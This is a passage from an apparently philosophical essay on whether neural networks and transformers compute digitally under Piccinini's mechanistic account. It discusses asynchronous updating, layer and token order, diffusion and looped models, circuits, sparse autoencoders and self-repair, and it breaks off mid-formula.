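Signal delays can matter as much as weights. In *Clocks all the way down*, Jirsa (2026) shuffled the delays in spiking networks while keeping the weights and connections fixed. The networks kept part of their capacity to represent different items but became much worse at retrieving sequences. When signals travelled instantly, the capacity to represent different items collapsed.

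Other networks tolerate irregular timing without special provision. *Vector Symbolic Finite State Machines in Attractor Neural Networks* (2022) describes a Hopfield-type network designed to work as a finite automaton, in which a pattern across many units represents each of the automaton's states. The network still worked when each unit had only a 10% chance of updating at each time step. A unit then waits ten steps on average, so the network changes state gradually and passes through mixtures that don't correspond to any of the automaton's states, like the intermediate voltages of a memory cell as it switches. These mixtures don't cause errors as long as the network settles before anything depends on its state. The need to settle presumably also limits how quickly inputs can follow one another.

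Piccinini's argument thus applies to whatever serves as the digit. If the digits are patterns across many units, each pattern has to be in place when it takes effect, but the individual units can update at different times.

### What can replace a clock

According to *The Computational Cost of Asynchronous Neural Communication*, theoretical work on neural computation usually assumes that neurons fire in shared rounds. The universal network that Siegelmann and Sontag described in 1992, for example, consists of "synchronously evolving processors". It needs shared rounds because of the way it stores counters in a single activation.

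Suppose the control units signal a stack to add one counter. If the unit that holds the stack updates twice before the signal ends, it adds two counters, and if it misses the signal, it adds none. Either way, its activation is a valid code, so nothing later in the network can detect the mistake.

Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) nevertheless prove that networks can be universal when they update one randomly chosen unit per step. Any such network has to work correctly even when units update late or more often than needed. The stack, for example, could use two units, A and B. While the signal to add a counter is on, B takes the value A/2 + 1/2, which stands for one more counter than A holds. Repeated updates don't change this value, because it depends only on A. A second signal then lets A copy B. That signal must not begin until B has updated at least once, so the network also needs a way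 to detect that B has updated.

In *Universality Frontier for Asynchronous Cellular Automata*, Baburin, Cook and colleagues work out such a system of reports for cellular automata, which are arrays of identical cells that update according to their neighbours' states. Every connection between two cells carries an arrow. A cell can update only when all its arrows point towards it, and it can then turn them towards its neighbours. Two neighbours can never update at once, because the arrow between them points to only one of them. Each cell goes through the same series of states whatever order the cells update in, provided that every cell keeps getting chances to update.

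Nehaniv (2003) showed that asynchronous networks of automata can simulate any synchronous one. Baburin and colleagues later did this with only four times as many states per cell for standard arrangements of neighbours, or three times as many if the cells form a line. In earlier constructions, the number of states per cell grew with the square of the original number.

But the reports have to travel in both directions. Baburin and colleagues prove that an asynchronous cellular automaton cannot be universal if each cell receives information from only one side, though a synchronous one can. Without a signal back from its neighbour, a cell cannot be made to wait until the neighbour has read its last value. Synchronous cells do not need this signal, because they all read at every tick of a shared clock.

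Engineers use the same principle in digital circuits that have no clock. One method gives each digit two wires. If the first wire is high, the digit is 0, and if the second is high, it is 1. If both are low, no digit has arrived yet. A column of the adder built this way waits until its carry wires show a digit, so a late carry delays the sum without changing it. After the next component reads the digit, it sends back a signal, and both wires return to low before another digit follows.

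This also determines how many digits a string contains. On a single wire, 11 looks the same as a long 1, and only a clock can tell them apart. With two wires, a gap separates each digit from the next, however long the digits last.

One reason to avoid a clock is the power it uses. *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems* reports that distributing the clock signal takes 20–45% of a modern synchronous chip's power. Gökmen and colleagues say that designs that block events with buffers and delays have, in effect, a distributed clock. This supports Piccinini's argument, because he requires components to act within suitable intervals, and local signals can set those intervals as well as a central clock can. The argument fails only if we take "synchronization" to mean that every component must follow the same beat.

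### Networks in continuous time

Some networks have no update steps at all. In *Neurons, Dynamics and Computation* (1994), Hopfield describes networks in which differential equations determine how each unit's input changes from moment to moment. A version with two units is

du₁/dt = −u₁ + tanh(g u₂)

du₂/dt = −u₂ + tanh(g u₁)

Each unit's level decays towards zero while the other unit pushes it up or down. The function tanh turns a level into an output between −1 and 1, and the gain g sets how steeply the output rises around zero.

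With a gain of 2, the network has two stable states, one with both units at about 0.96 and the other with both at about −0.96. If it starts at exactly (+1, −1), the two levels shrink together and the network comes to rest at (0, 0), which none of the stepwise versions did. This balance is unstable, so the slightest disturbance sends the network to one of the stable states. If it starts at (+1, −0.9), for example, both units end at about 0.96.

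An ordinary memory cell works in much the same way. It typically contains two inverters in a loop, each holding the other in place. If the cell captures an input that is still changing, it can hover near its balance point before falling to one side. Engineers allow extra time for this, but a small risk of error remains.

The two stable states exist whether or not anyone observes the network. If the gain is 0.5 instead of 2, they disappear, and the network settles at (0, 0) from every starting point. Hopfield notes that in networks with symmetric weights and high gain, units usually settle at full activity or none, so each stable state is a string of 1s and 0s.

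An observer could sample the two-unit network at intervals and record only the sign of each unit. With a gain of 2, the record stops changing once the network has settled, and small pushes do not alter it, so sampling reveals digits that the network maintains. With a gain of 0.5, a start at (1, 0.5) gives a record of plus signs and a start at (−1, −0.5) gives minus signs. The record looks just as digital, but here the digits come from the sampling, because both runs are fading towards the same point and any small disturbance is soon larger than the difference between them.

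Sampling can also miss digits. In *Computation Emerges from Adaptive Synchronization of Networking Neurons*, a neuron represents one binary value by keeping in step with a reference signal and the other by falling out of step. These digits are enough for Boolean operations, but an observer cannot identify one from the neuron's activity at a single instant and has to compare the neuron with the reference signal over a long enough period.

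When a component of the system does the sampling, it can create digits that the rest of the system then uses. For example, a memory cell can read a changing voltage at each clock tick and push it to the nearest standard value. The code that picks a token from a language model's probabilities has a similar role.

Hopfield suggests treating one complete settling of the network as the basic computing step of a brain, comparable to a computer's clock cycle. The end of each settling is then a natural moment to read a continuous network's digits. This suits networks that come to rest between inputs better than those that constantly receive new input, which may never settle.

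Researchers usually simulate continuous networks on digital computers, which brings the steps back. The simplest method calculates the current rates of change, multiplies them by a time step and adds the results to the current levels. With a time step of 1, this turns the first equation into

new u₁ = tanh(g u₂)

and the second into the matching formula for u₂. These are synchronous updates. With a gain of 2, the simulated network alternates forever from (+1, −1), and even from (+1, −0.9), although the equations allow no such cycle. Halving the time step makes the alternation disappear. A researcher who finds repeating states in a simulation can therefore shorten the time step to see whether they belong to the network or to the method of calculation.

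## Whether a transformer's layers and tokens have a fixed order

In the two-unit network, the result depended on the order of updates as well as on the weights. A transformer has two orders, the order of the tokens in the text and the order of the layers that each token's vector passes through. (A layer here means one of the blocks described earlier, with its attention and feedforward network.) Engineers choose both orders when they build a model, but the trained model may depend on them heavily or hardly at all.

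Each token has a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. A layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling, Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, writes a layer as two additions:

x′ = x + attention(x)

new x = x′ + feedforward(x′)

Only the attention step brings in anything from other tokens.

### The order of tokens

Attention calculates the weights for its weighted sum by comparing a token's vector with the vector of every token it can attend to. Each comparison gives a score *s*, and the weight is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all those tokens. This calculation doesn't use the tokens' positions.

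Suppose each vector is a single number, 1 for token A and 2 for token B, and a score is the product of two of these numbers. Token A's score is 1 with itself and 2 with B, which gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73 and an output of 1.73. The table also shows the outputs under causal masking, where each token's output depends only on that token and earlier ones.

| Text | Every token visible | Causal masking |
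|---|---|---|
| AB | A: 1.73, B: 1.88 | A: 1.00, B: 1.88 |
| BA | B: 1.88, A: 1.73 | B: 2.00, A: 1.73 |

When every token is visible, reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs in the same way. Attention then treats the text as an unordered collection, in which repeated tokens count but positions do not. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that adding layers does not help, because if one layer ignores order, the next has no information from which to recover it. According to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), such a network accepts either every reordering of a string or none. It could not learn the Tomita language made up of repetitions of *ab*, because it would have to accept *aabb* whenever it accepted *abab*.

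Engineers supply the missing order in two ways. One is a position code, such as a vector for "first" or "second" that the model adds to the token's own vector. The other is causal masking, which can be enough by itself. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) cites earlier work that successfully trained masked transformers without position codes.

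A transformer needs at least two layers for masking to make the last token's output depend on the order of the earlier tokens. In the texts ABC and BAC, C attends to the same tokens in the first layer, so its output from that layer is the same. But the first layer gives A and B different outputs in the two texts, as the table shows, and the second layer can use that difference.

With either method, the same tokens in a different order can produce a different output, as the mechanistic account requires of a string. Piccinini counts the addresses in a computer's memory as a kind of order, and position codes work in much the same way. This is a reply to the objection that a position code only labels each item, so that attention still works on an unordered collection of labelled items. A transformer with neither position codes nor masking would fail the account's requirement, because it would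 process unordered collections of digits rather than strings.

### Writing tokens out of order

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it picks tokens in the order they appear in the text. In text diffusion models, the two orders can differ. *dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026) describes a masked version, which starts with a row of placeholders after the prompt. At each step, the model predicts a token for every placeholder, using the text on both sides, and fills in some of them, usually those with the most confident predictions. If it fills two at a time, a row of eight takes four steps.

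The same weights can produce different text depending on the order in which the software fills the word slots. Suppose a model has to name a city in two words, and gives "Las Vegas" a probability of 40%, "New York" 31% and "New Orleans" 29%. The most probable first word is "New", at 60%, and the most probable second word is "Vegas", at 40%. If the software always picks the most probable word, filling the first slot first produces "New York", filling the second slot first produces "Las Vegas", and filling both at once produces "New Vegas".

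In practice, diffusion models stay fairly close to left-to-right order. Xue and colleagues measured how often a model filled the left position of a pair before the right one, which would be 0.5 for random order and 1 for strict left-to-right order. For adjacent positions, their four models scored about 0.64. For all pairs, the models they compared scored between 0.88 and 0.97. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) suggests that this happens because the easiest token to predict is usually the one right after the text already in place.

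Diffusion language models often lose little when forced to write in a strict order. *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the diffusion model Dream solved 52.4% of a set of programming problems when it had to write from left to right, 0.6 percentage points more than its best result with a free order. Thakoor (2026) reports in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* that Google's DiffusionGemma, which refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel, can also write from left to right with only a minor loss.

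The order in which a model fills in tokens matters more when the text has to present things in an awkward sequence. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, asked models to state the answer to a maths problem before the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, solved about 23% of a set of school-level problems this way, far fewer than when the reasoning came first. The diffusion model LLaDA solved about 55% in either order.

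Yu and colleagues also gave LLaDA problems with increasingly difficult formulas and allowed it 256 steps to write each answer. The table shows the average step by which it had filled in the whole answer.

| Formula | Forced left to right | Most confident first |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| X + Y − Z | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 11.9 | 63.1 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 13.4 | 203.1 |

When LLaDA could generate text in any order, it generated harder answers later, even though they came first in the text. It still got only one problem of the hardest type right.

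A diffusion model's tokens therefore have a fixed order in space but not in time. The model can still compute digitally, because its state between steps is a string of tokens and placeholders from a finite list. The weights alone do not determine which output string goes with which input, so a general rule for the whole system has to include the method for choosing the next slot, just as the rule for an ordinary language model has to include the method for choosing a token.

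### Deleting and swapping layers

The mechanistic account requires the order of tokens to matter, but not the order of layers. The order of layers bears instead on what each layer's function is. Whether two layers can trade places depends on what they do. Suppose the running vector is a single number that starts at 1. If one layer adds 2 and the other adds 3, the result is 6 in either order. If one adds 2 and the other doubles the number, the result is 6 when the doubling comes last and 4 when it comes first.

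Order can also matter very little because both changes are small. If the starting number is 1, one layer adds 0.02, and another adds 2% of the number it receives, the result is 1.0404 when the 0.02 is added first and 1.04 when it is added second. Swapping the layers changes the result by 0.0004, whereas removing either one changes it by about 0.02.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models without retraining them. The models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy at predicting tokens, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Changing the first layer, however, severely damaged performance.

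In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged stretches of middle layers in the 32-layer Llama2-7B. Running these layers in reverse or random order did less damage than skipping them. Running them in parallel on the same input and averaging the results also did less damage than skipping them, although it badly hurt performance on maths word problems. Replacing them all with copies of the centre layer did the most damage. The middle layers therefore seem to do different jobs on vectors in a shared format.

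Garcia has since separated two questions that such experiments can confuse. Copying one layer's weights over another's tests whether the two layers do the same job, and swapping their positions tests whether the order of the jobs matters. In the four-bit adder, for example, copying the second column's circuit over the third's changes nothing if the two have the same design. Garcia measured how much each change shifted the model's next-token probabilities, on a scale where 0 means no shift.

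In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping two neighbouring layers shifted the probabilities less than copying did for all 31 pairs, and on average only 30% as much. In Qwen3-8B, copying shifted the probabilities by at least 0.10 for every neighbouring pair with a usable measurement, which Garcia takes as a sign that the layers compute different functions. Some of the same layers could still be swapped with little effect, so layers can have distinct functions without having to be in exact positions.

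However, the damage varies greatly from layer to layer. The table shows what happened when Garcia removed a single layer from Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

| Layer removed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0% |
| 6 | 73.9% |
| 7 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 6.6% |
| 17 | 2.5% |
| 32 | 11.2% |

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, also found a boundary at layer 6 of this model. They skipped or repeated every possible run of consecutive layers and tested the model on exam questions. Accuracy collapsed whenever the run included layers from both sides of layer 6. Skipping layers past layer 25 did little harm. Repeating layers 18 to 22 made the model slightly more accurate, although it had not been trained to run them twice.

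### Stages of processing

These results suggest that a model has stages, and that a layer's stage matters more than its exact position within that stage. Lad and colleagues proposed four stages. The first joins neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the second builds up features of the text. The third turns those features into predictions of the next token, and the last sharpens the predictions. They presented the four stages as a hypothesis and described the boundaries between them as fuzzy.

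The differences between depths also last through much of training. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, bypassed one layer at a time at several points in the training of five models. By the end of training, bypassing a layer other than the first or last changed the model's top prediction at an average of 13% of positions in OLMo-2 7B and 27% in the smaller OLMo-2 1B. The ranking of layers by sensitivity was similar early and late in training, with a typical correlation of 0.68, although the sensitivity of individual layers changed a good deal.

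A layer's position is part of its identity if swapping it with another layer makes the model perform much worse. By this standard, the first layer's exact position is part of its identity, but for many middle layers only the general stage of the network matters. An explanation of the model could then describe a group of middle layers as contributing to a shared vector in no fixed order.

Whether a transformer's layers have a fixed order depends on the task. Sun and colleagues found that rearranging layers hurt performance most on maths and reasoning problems, and less on tests of common sense. A swap that barely changes the average prediction on ordinary text could still ruin the few predictions that depend on one layer using another's result. Two layers might therefore have a fixed order for arithmetic but not for completing an everyday sentence.

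Models may also tolerate swapped layers partly because each layer makes only a small change to the running vector. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that layers in the second half of a model contribute much less to the running vector than those in the first half. They also found no evidence that models use extra depth to combine intermediate results on problems with many steps. To test whether a swap is harmless because the layers' changes are small or because they are independent, researchers could compare how much performance drops when two layers are swapped with how much it drops when both are removed. A small drop from swapping and a large drop from removal would be better evidence that position does not matter than a harmless swap of two layers the model hardly needs.

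Westerhoff and colleagues searched six models for sequences of layers, with some skipped or repeated, that would turn a wrong answer into a right one. They found many, but this may not mean that each question has its own best order. Undoing a single change usually made the answer wrong again, and on multiple-choice questions the sequences were fitted to the position of the right option more than to the content. The search also used the right answers to judge each sequence, so some of its successes were probably luck. When the researchers trained a small network to choose a sequence for each question, its first choice was the standard order in every model.

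### Models that choose the order

*Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer built to run its middle layers in different orders. The layers at either end are fixed, and a small network called a router picks each middle layer in turn from a store. The router chooses separately for each stretch of text, and it can use a layer several times or not at all.

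Rahmani and colleagues trained such models to solve mazes using five methods, including breadth-first search, which explores all routes a step at a time, and depth-first search, which follows one route to its end before trying the next. During training, only the router received the name of the method. The researchers then found the typical sequence of layers for each method, removed the name and forced the model to follow one of these sequences. The model used the matching method almost 100% of the time. They got the same result with five ways of solving sudoku.

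In this model, the sequence of layers largely determines which method the model uses, much as a program does in a computer. A list of the layers and their weights would not show which method was in use. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of order, because two sequences can also differ in which layers they include and how often. Forcing a sequence also fixed how strongly each layer contributed. The model also adjusts the vectors inside each layer by amounts that depend on the step, so a layer does not perform exactly the same operation at early and late steps.

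### One layer in several roles

A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers repeatedly. The model Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, four that it repeats, and two closing layers, according to *LoopCD* (2026). It stores only eight layers, but runs 132 when it repeats the middle four 32 times. Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192, as *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes.

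Engineers who loop a transformer's layers can also choose the order in which the layers repeat. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) distinguishes repeating the whole stack from repeating each layer before moving on to the next. With two layers, F and G, each used twice, the orders are FGFG and FFGG. If F adds 2, G doubles and the starting number is 1, the first order gives 16 and the second gives 20.

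The components of a looped model can be counted by its stored weights or as virtual layers, which count each run of a layer separately. The better count depends on whether a layer does the same thing every time. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied this in four models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. In three of them, the vectors leaving each layer soon settled to almost the same values on every loop, and these values differed between layers. Each layer's attention then settled as well, and every loop went through a similar series of stages. This suggests that each stored layer has one steady role.

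A layer's position also seems to matter more in looped models than in ordinary ones. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that looped models lose more accuracy when researchers swap their layers, as one would expect if a few layers have to carry out all the stages.

But Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found a looped block whose role changes. They trained small models on a puzzle in which each node of a graph points to one other node, and the model must name the node eight steps from the start. On some walks, a model that looped eight times mostly moved one step per loop, which was enough to reach the answer. On others, its provisional answer mostly moved two steps at a time.

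Wu and colleagues then froze the weights of a model that looped six times and trained small adjustments to the vectors entering one extra loop. With one adjustment, the block moved one step beyond the answer in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without it. With another, it moved two steps in 98.2%. The adjustments treated each token separately, so they could not look anything up in the graph, and the block had to find the next node. Control was less reliable over many loops. When the researchers mixed the two adjustments over eight extra loops, only 10.1% of the final answers were right.

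The adjustments worked largely by changing which tokens attended to which. A lightly retrained version of Ouro-2.6B had to track a letter as it passed between people. It got none of 256 answers right without the adjustments and 251 right with the vectors adjusted. Copying only the adjusted run's attention weights at one loop into an unadjusted run gave 248 right answers.

A processor's arithmetic circuit is one component that adds or subtracts depending on a control signal. The looped block in these experiments can be described the same way, with part of the incoming vector serving as the control signal. Counting virtual layers would assign one-step and two-step moves to different components, even though the same weights perform both.

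In a processor, the control signal is a string of digits. Nobody has shown that the looped block's signal is digital, but researchers could test this by giving the block different mixtures of the two adjusted vectors. A sudden switch from one-step to two-step moves would suggest that the signal is digital, while a gradual change in the probabilities of those moves would suggest that it is continuous.

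## Which parts of a network count as its components

A looped block can do several jobs with the same weights, which makes its components hard to count. More basically, many networks may not have computing components at all. Piccinini argued in 2007 that typical connectionist networks are "computationally primitive", like logic gates. On this view, the units have functions, but an explanation of the network does not split its computation into simpler ones that the parts perform. The four-bit adder's computation does split this way, because each column adds its own pair of digits.

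The small XOR network described earlier takes in and gives out binary digits, but not all of its parts work in binary. Its second hidden unit is an AND gate, while its first outputs 0, 1 or 2.

Piccinini's claim can be tested by experiment in larger networks. Researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that produces one behaviour. They then test the circuit by removing a part and measuring what changes, a method called ablation.

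### A circuit for completing a sentence

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, the right completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". The model scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are attention operations that run side by side with separate weights.

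Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does most of the work. Its main steps are:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads send a signal that keeps later heads from attending to "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The researchers ablated a head by replacing its output with its average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps what these sentences have in common. Setting the output to zero gave noisier results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the average.

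The researchers also changed single routes through the network, a method they call path patching. For three heads, the name movers, changing only what each head sends directly to the output greatly reduced Mary's lead over John. For four earlier heads, changing only what they send to the name movers also reduced her lead. In a separate test, the researchers gave each name mover the vector for a name and computed what it would write. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

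The circuit is an incomplete explanation. It failed the hardest tests of whether it included every head that matters, and the researchers left the feedforward networks in place throughout. Removing every feedforward network after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

Even so, the circuit is evidence against treating GPT-2 as computationally primitive. Detecting a repeated name and copying a name are both simpler than the whole task, and the result of one step affects the next. We don't know whether the attention heads exchange digits, so the circuit shows that the task is divided into simpler computations in the generic sense, but not that those computations are digital.

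*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes a 2021 test by researchers at OpenAI. They traced how an image classifier, InceptionV1, detects curves by combining simpler detectors for lines and early curves, then set the weights of a blank network by hand to combine detectors in the same way. The handmade curve detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did. The researchers could copy the method only because curve detection splits into simpler steps.

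### Units, heads and directions

Piccinini leaves it to "the relevant community of scientists" to identify a mechanism's components. That community has not agreed on what the components of a trained network are. Its main candidates differ in what makes something one component rather than two.

| Candidate | What distinguishes one from another |
|---|---|
| Single unit | Its place in a layer |
| Attention head | Its place in a layer, and often the token at which it acts |
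| Feature | Its direction in activation space |
| Piece of the weights | The directions it reads and writes, and the inputs that need it |

When a part acts can matter as much as where it is in the network. A transformer runs the same heads at every token, and Wang and colleagues counted a head at two token positions as two parts. The circuit they found uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, but only 1.1% of the combinations of head and position.

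Single units are the easiest parts to locate, but many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Suppose a hidden state has two units and the network needs three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit has the value −0.5 for both B and C, so its value doesn't distinguish them. A later unit can still detect A by measuring how far the state extends along A's direction. The result is 1 when only A is present and −0.5 when only B or C is, and a ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. If A and B are both present, both readings fall to 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

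A sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering such directions. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. For an activation vector *h*, it computes

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, zᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of *h*. Training minimizes

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

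The first term penalizes poor reconstructions, and the second penalizes activity, so that only a few features are active for each input. The number of features, *m*, is usually much larger than the number of units. In one case that Rabiza describes, researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In a blind test, a human evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than the units.

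Features have their own problems, reviewed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of the S feature's direction. Anyone who used the S feature to detect words that start with S would then miss "short". Features also split as the autoencoder grows. A small autoencoder may have one feature for "bank", while a larger one may have separate features for investment banks and river banks.

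If splitting eventually stopped, the last features could count as the network's basic parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found no sign of such a basic set. Small autoencoders missed information that larger ones captured. But when they trained a further autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one, many of those features turned out to be combinations of features from a smaller one, so they could be divided further.

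Even autoencoders of the same size learn different features when their starting weights differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets those weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

Some of this disagreement is less serious than it looks. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that recur across random seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict tokens. The other features matter little individually, but they reflect small subspaces that do recur.

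In the clock from the section on modular addition, an autoencoder can reconstruct all twelve hours from four directions, pointing at 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock, with at most two active at a time. Directions pointing at 1, 4, 7 and 10 o'clock work equally well. The two sets share no directions but span the same plane. If the network adds by rotating points in that plane, the plane is a better candidate for a component than any of the eight directions.

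How cleanly a network divides into components also depends partly on how engineers train it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained so that most of their weights are zero. For simple tasks, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about as well, and removing these circuits severely impaired performance on the tasks.

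### Pieces of the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not the operation that produced them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the reasoning behind an alternative: if training writes mechanisms into the weights, researchers should look for mechanisms there. Parameter decomposition splits each matrix of weights into a sum of simple pieces,

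W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece of the weights measures how far its input extends along a direction *v*, then adds a direction *u*, scaled by that amount, to the output. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements for these pieces. They must add up to the original weights, and each must be as simple as possible. Each input should need as few pieces as possible, and removing any combination of the pieces it doesn't need must leave the output unchanged.

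The words "in any combination" are needed because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 2 to a token's score and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removed them together would wrongly classify them as idle. Removing either one alone shows that both affect the score.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. While another network learned to predict which pieces each input needs, the researchers weakened or removed the other pieces, both at random and in combinations an algorithm chose to do the most damage. About 10,000 pieces were in use in the result, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token.

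These pieces span multiple attention heads. Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token, and researchers usually treat that head as the component responsible. In this model, Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to a pair of pieces spread over several heads in one layer, rather than to a single head. Removing the interaction between the two pieces destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended substantially to them.

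Unlike features, the pieces also did not split into smaller ones when more were available. Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

The decomposition does less well on its central requirement, that removing supposedly idle pieces should leave the output unchanged. An algorithm that searched for the most damaging removal shifted the model's output probabilities by 0.83 with 20 steps and by 40.2 with 320, on a scale where 0 means no shift. Removing certain combinations of pieces that look idle can therefore severely disrupt the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks is too strict a requirement, because the algorithm can exploit random noise in circuits that an input barely uses, but they have no settled view of how much resistance is enough.

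The pieces also depend on the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each *v* from one run with the most similar *v* from another, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average similarity was 0.52, compared with 0.13 before training. The transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, scored 0.81 with its usual training. The researchers doubt that there is a single correct set of pieces and suspect that many sets may describe the network equally faithfully.

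Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the choice of components by tying each one to the activation features it reads or writes. They have applied this method to Qwen-3-8B. The method helps only to the extent that the features are stable.

Features and pieces of the weights also fit awkwardly into Piccinini's definition, which explains a mechanism through its "spatiotemporal components". Many features share the same units, and many pieces share the same weights, so none has its own location. Rabiza answers the related objection that a network defined by equations leaves out the physical parts a mechanism must have. Rabiza treats a functional description of a network as a sketch of a mechanism, which specifies what the physical parts must be able to do but not how they do it.

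### Many explanations for one network

Which parts belong to a mechanism depends partly on what one wants to explain. Piccinini notes that a heart's noises belong in an explanation of how physicians diagnose patients. Similarly, how we describe an attention head can depend on the task we are studying. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that part of the name circuit in a larger version of GPT-2 is a general routine for copying one item from a list of options, so "name mover" describes what those heads do in one task.

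Piccinini adds that once the phenomenon is fixed, "the question of what explains the phenomenon has an objective answer". Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests can find that answer. They trained a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR.

They first ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 gave the right output every time. For each of those 85, they then looked for consistent ways to read the units as logic gates. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, and 45,543 in all.

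Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that matched the intermediate steps. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", for example, or as "A without B, or B without A". A match was perfect if changing the units' activations always affected the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

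Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates. Language models have far more units than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so these results do not settle how many rival explanations their behaviours have.

The count of 85 circuits overstates the disagreement, because a circuit with an idle connection added counts as a second circuit. The test is also lenient, because it removes everything outside the circuit at once and covers only the four cases that two binary inputs allow, plus some added noise. Requiring idle parts to be removable in any combination would probably eliminate many of the 85.

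The rival algorithms are harder to dismiss, since both passed a test that intervenes on the network's internal states. Piccinini could reply that the network has one real organization and that the test is too weak to reveal it. That reply would preserve objectivity, but it would also mean that passing such a test does not establish which computation a network performs.

### Parts that make up for one another

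Ablation can also understate a component's contribution, because other components may compensate when it is removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2, Mary's lead over John fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally contributed little, began to copy the name, and Wang and colleagues called these backup name movers.

Researchers have since found such self-repair in other models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers and saw another layer compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair head by head in Pythia-1B and found imperfect repair for many heads in the later layers.

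Self-repair makes ablation a less reliable way to find out what a part does. If a behaviour survives the removal of a part, the part may have contributed nothing to it, or other parts may have taken over. Ablation can also be misleading about the backup heads, because it causes them to do work that they do not do in the intact network.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing takes over at all. On their account, the compensating parts already oppose the removed part in the intact model, and removing it merely ends the opposition. They describe a later part's contribution to the right answer as

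E(λ) = own + γλ

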